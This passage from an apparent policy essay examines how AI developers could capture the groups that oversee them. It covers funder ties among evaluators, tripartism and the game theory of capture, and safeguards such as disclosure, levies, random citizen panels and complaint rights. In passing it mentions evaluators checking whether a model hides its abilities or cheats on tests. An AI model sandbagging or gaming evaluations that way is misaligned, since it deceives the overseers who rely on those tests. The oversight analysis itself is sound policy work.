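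The partnership was useful to its corporate members without anyone having to bribe or threaten Access Now, so it is a poor example of capture under Carpenter and Moss's conditions and a better example of what Arnstein called tokenism.

### A small community of evaluators and funders

Personal relationships and investments also tie some outside groups to developers. Many people who evaluate frontier models, pay for evaluations or work on safety at developers have known one another for years. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI risk. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, though he has reportedly moved most of that stake into a nonprofit vehicle.

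Apollo Research and Redwood Research have both received grants from Coefficient Giving. The OpenAI Foundation's head of life sciences came from Coefficient Giving, according to Observer. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after he left OpenAI.

Critics think these ties create ideal conditions for cultural capture. An evaluator may find it hard to accuse a developer of recklessness if her friends work there and her largest donor has a family connection to its leadership. Shared beliefs may matter more than friendships. Many people in this community think advanced AI could kill everyone and that careful companies should build it before careless ones do. An evaluator who accepts this will question how Anthropic trains its models but may never ask whether it should train them at all.

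Defenders reply that few other experts were available. Few people outside this community took the danger of losing control of AI seriously before about 2022, so most people with ten years' experience of the subject belong to it. A rule against hiring anyone with a friend at a developer would exclude many of the people who know how a model might cheat on a test. Sharing the community's fear of losing control of AI could also make overseers stricter with developers.

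METR's reviews partly support the defenders. METR said that Anthropic's public report had understated its acceleration, and Ajeya Cotra, who spent years at Open Philanthropy before joining METR, thought Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. Both were willing to contradict a developer on facts. But the critics worry about questions that reviewer and developer both take for granted, and a good answer to a narrow question doesn't show whether another reviewer would have asked a different one.

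The claim that no other experts exist is also weaker for some tasks than for others. Judging whether a model is hiding its abilities may require years of experience in the field. But statisticians with no personal ties to the AI field could check how METR estimated a growth rate, and aviation accident investigators could examine why OpenAI ignored the warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Overseers could add such people to evaluation teams without excluding anyone.

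### Capture by a cause

Groups other than companies can also divert an overseer. Donors who fear human extinction may steer evaluators toward bioweapons and loss of control, and away from chatbots that harm teenagers or software that unfairly rejects job applicants. A union could press for a safety rule because the rule would protect jobs. In each case the overseer would be serving one section of the public that is convinced it speaks for everyone.

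Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said that the fellows drew attention to distant catastrophes at the expense of present harms, and that the licensing rules some in this network favoured would help the leading companies. Horizon said it existed to supply expertise and did not promote particular policies. Congress lacked technical staff and the fellows filled that gap, but a donor that pays for expertise in one kind of risk will make that risk easier for officials to understand.

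Funders outside the industry have preferences too. Humanity AI (2026), a fund backed by a group of philanthropic foundations, offered $10 million for projects in which communities decide how AI is built and governed. Among projects that depend on AI models, it gives priority to those using open models, which anyone can download. This preference is legitimate, but it puts the fund on one side of a dispute over whether developers should release their most capable models openly.

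It is harder to accuse a cause of capturing an overseer than to accuse a company, because the cause's supporters gain no profit and believe they are defending the public interest. A practical test is to compare the overseer's work with its mandate. If California told a verifier to assess risks to children and it spent nearly all its time on bioweapons, the verifier would have failed even if bioweapons are more dangerous. The state could change the mandate, but a donor shouldn't be able to change it quietly.

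### The case for a third party with power

In *Tripartism: Regulatory Capture and Empowerment* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators on their own are also exposed to capture, and that the best protection is a public interest group with real power.

They started from a game that the political scientist John Scholz had used to describe regulation. A company can comply with the purpose of the rules or evade them, and the regulator can be flexible or strict. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with the company's first and the regulator's second.

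| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Company evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the company and the regulator meet only once, the company does better by evading, whether the regulator is flexible or strict, and the regulator does better by being strict, whether the company complies or evades. Each ends up with 1, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. If they meet repeatedly, cooperating can be the better choice. Suppose the regulator permanently stops being flexible after a single evasion. A company that evades then gains an extra 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so it should comply if the chance of another round is always at least 50%.

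Cooperation therefore depends on the same people dealing with each other for a long time, with enough discretion to reward good behaviour. These conditions also make capture easier. Suppose the regulator's payoffs represent the public interest, and the official in charge personally loses only 1 by ignoring an evasion. A favour that costs the company 1.5 might win the official over. The company would then keep 3.5, which is more than the 3 it gets by complying. Rotating officials or limiting their discretion makes both such deals and honest cooperation harder.

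Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the long relationship between regulator and company but have a public interest group watch it. Under their proposal, tripartism, the group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. In the example, the corrupt deal stops being worthwhile if the group's lawsuits would cost the company more than 0.5 on average. The company could try to capture the group too, but it would then have to pay both the group and the regulator.

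The three powers, a seat, access to information and the right to sue, depend on one another. A group with a seat but no information has to believe what the company tells it, and a group that can't sue has to rely on an official who may be captured. American AI law gives civil society little more than a chance to be consulted. This exposes outside groups to developers' attempts to influence them without giving them the powers they need to help prevent capture.

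Some evidence comes from workplaces, where elected union representatives have a role like the one Ayres and Braithwaite describe. In *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (1995), Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl found that British workplaces with joint safety committees whose employee members were all chosen by unions had fewer injuries than those where managers alone decided on health and safety. Employers who accept such committees may differ in other ways, so the committees may not explain the whole difference. Workers can also see a missing machine guard, whereas a civil society group would need access to a developer's records to see a comparable fault.

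Full access to information would be the hardest part to apply to frontier AI. A group that receives everything the regulator has could leak details of a model's defences, and a small charity would be easier to hack than a government agency. The state could instead clear one or two of the group's delegates to read such material on secure premises. The delegates would see what the regulator sees, but they couldn't easily ask colleagues for help understanding it.

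### Who guards the third party

A company that can capture a regulator can also capture a charity that holds a seat in oversight. An overseer added to watch the charity could be captured too, so Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the seat contestable. A rival group could win it from one that had grown too friendly with the company, and members could vote out their group's leaders. The possibility of losing the seat should keep the group alert even if nobody challenges it.

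Letting groups compete for an oversight seat works best when the people who award it have a stake in the outcome and can judge performance, as workers do when they choose a safety representative. It is less clear who would choose for AI, because there is no membership list of the people a catastrophe would affect. If nonprofits voted, a developer could fund enough friendly ones to win. For scale, the OpenAI Foundation has made about 370 community grants in two rounds. If officials chose, a captured official could pick a captured group. A legislature or a panel drawn from several public bodies would be safer, though slower and more political.

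A third party can also be too zealous. A group whose donors reward confrontation might sue over every minor breach. In the game above, a company that gets strict treatment receives 0 if it complies and 1 if it evades, so the zealous group would give the company a reason to stop cooperating and hide its mistakes. At an AI developer, that could mean fewer internal investigations and fewer written warnings.

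Ayres and Braithwaite thought contestability would also help here, because a more reasonable group could take the seat. They hoped that regular dealings with the company would make many groups more responsible. A critic would call some of that softening capture. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted this and concluded that some forms of capture are desirable. A regulator who overlooks a paperwork violation because the company has promised a larger improvement in safety may have served the public well. An outsider would need to see whether the company made the improvement.

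### Why independence matters more than numbers

In the earlier capture calculation, a developer stood to gain 100 from a slanted report and had to spend 75 to win over one overseer. If it has to win over three separate overseers, it must spend 225, more than it would gain. But if one favour wins over all three, the cost falls back to 75. This could happen if they share a donor, rely on the same contact at the company for access, or take their facts from the same report.

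Two overseers would be enough in this example, since winning over both costs 150. Ten overseers who share one donor could be weaker than two with separate donors. So when developers or governments list the organisations they consulted, the length of the list means little unless readers also know who funds those organisations and where they got their information.

The calculation also holds only if the developer needs every overseer to agree. If one favourable report is enough, adding overseers makes capture easier, because the developer can choose whichever is easiest to capture. So a state that wants to use several overseers to guard against capture has to let each of them object, and has to publish the objections.

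Adding overseers does not make capture more expensive if they all sincerely agree with the developer, because none of them needs to be paid. Extra reviewers also give less protection against honest mistakes when they think alike. If each of three reviewers has a 20 per cent chance of missing a danger and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). If they share a blind spot, the chance may stay at 20 per cent. Different training and outlooks are therefore valuable even when nobody suspects corruption.

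### Safeguards for outside groups

#### Disclosure of funders

Disclosure would help overseers tell who has influenced a group. A group that comments on AI rules, advises an overseer or holds a seat could be required to declare the amount, date and purpose of any money it receives from a developer, its foundation or its executives. McCoy and colleagues recommended a similar law for payments to patient groups, and France already has one.

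Developers should bear most of the duty to disclose their funding of outside groups, as drug companies do under American law for their payments to doctors. They keep better accounts than small charities, and one list per developer would show how many groups it supports. The list should include money that reaches groups through intermediaries. The OpenAI Foundation funds organisations that support local newsrooms, so some outlets may benefit without appearing among its grantees.

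Groups should not have to name every donor. The Midas Project's experience suggests why a critic might not want a developer to have that list. Requiring groups to disclose only money from developers and their competitors would cover the main conflict of interest, including the kind OpenAI said it was looking for. But funding disclosures can't reveal a shared belief or a complaint that nobody made, and they help only if officials read them.

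#### Public money and levies

A group that doesn't rely on a developer to pay its staff can risk offending that developer. California already does something similar for utilities. Its Public Utilities Commission can order a power company to pay the costs of a consumer group that has contributed substantially to a decision about the company. The company has no say over who gets the money, so a group can oppose it and still be paid.

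A similar levy on frontier developers would be tiny compared with their spending on computing. But the commission decides whose contribution was substantial, so a group may hesitate to criticise the commission. For AI, someone other than the overseer should award the money. Paying groups after they have done the work also favours those that can afford to wait, so a small community organisation would need some of the money in advance.

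#### Rotation

Fixed terms limit how long a developer can benefit from befriending a group, but they sacrifice expertise and cooperation, just as rotating evaluators or officials does. They also do little if the next group has the same donor and friends. Staggered terms of perhaps three years, with a bar on consecutive seats for groups that share a major funder, would reduce some of these problems.

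#### Citizens chosen by lot

A developer can't cultivate the members of a randomly chosen panel in advance, because no one knows who they will be. Even if it had won over one adult in 50, a panel of 24 would have almost no chance of a friendly majority, though it would have a 38 per cent chance of including at least one of those people. Oregon has used panels of about this size to study ballot measures for several days and write a summary for voters.

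Such a panel could sensibly judge how much risk the public should accept in exchange for faster medical research, but it would be badly suited to checking whether OpenAI had isolated its test agents. Its members would also depend on the experts who briefed them, so a developer could try to influence the choice of those experts instead. Giving critics and developers equal time, and letting the panel call its own witnesses, would make this harder.

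#### A right to start an inquiry

The most promising safeguard is to let outside groups trigger an inquiry without letting them decide it. Britain's super-complaint system does this by giving designated groups a right to a reasoned answer. If any one of ten designated groups can start an inquiry, a developer has to silence all ten to prevent it, whereas it would need to win over only six to control a majority vote on the result.

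Letting outside groups raise complaints while only the overseer judges them also limits the damage from a zealous or captured group. A group that complains about trivial matters wastes some of the overseer's time but can't punish anyone. If a competitor secretly funds a group, the overseer can still judge the group's questions on the evidence. The overseer could suspend a group after several baseless complaints, as long as it had to publish its reasons and the group could appeal to someone else.

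This arrangement still needs an honest overseer, since a captured one can open an inquiry and falsely report that it found nothing. Letting the group, or at least its cleared delegate, see the evidence would make a false report riskier for the overseer. The group could then say publicly that it disagreed, even if it couldn't reveal why.
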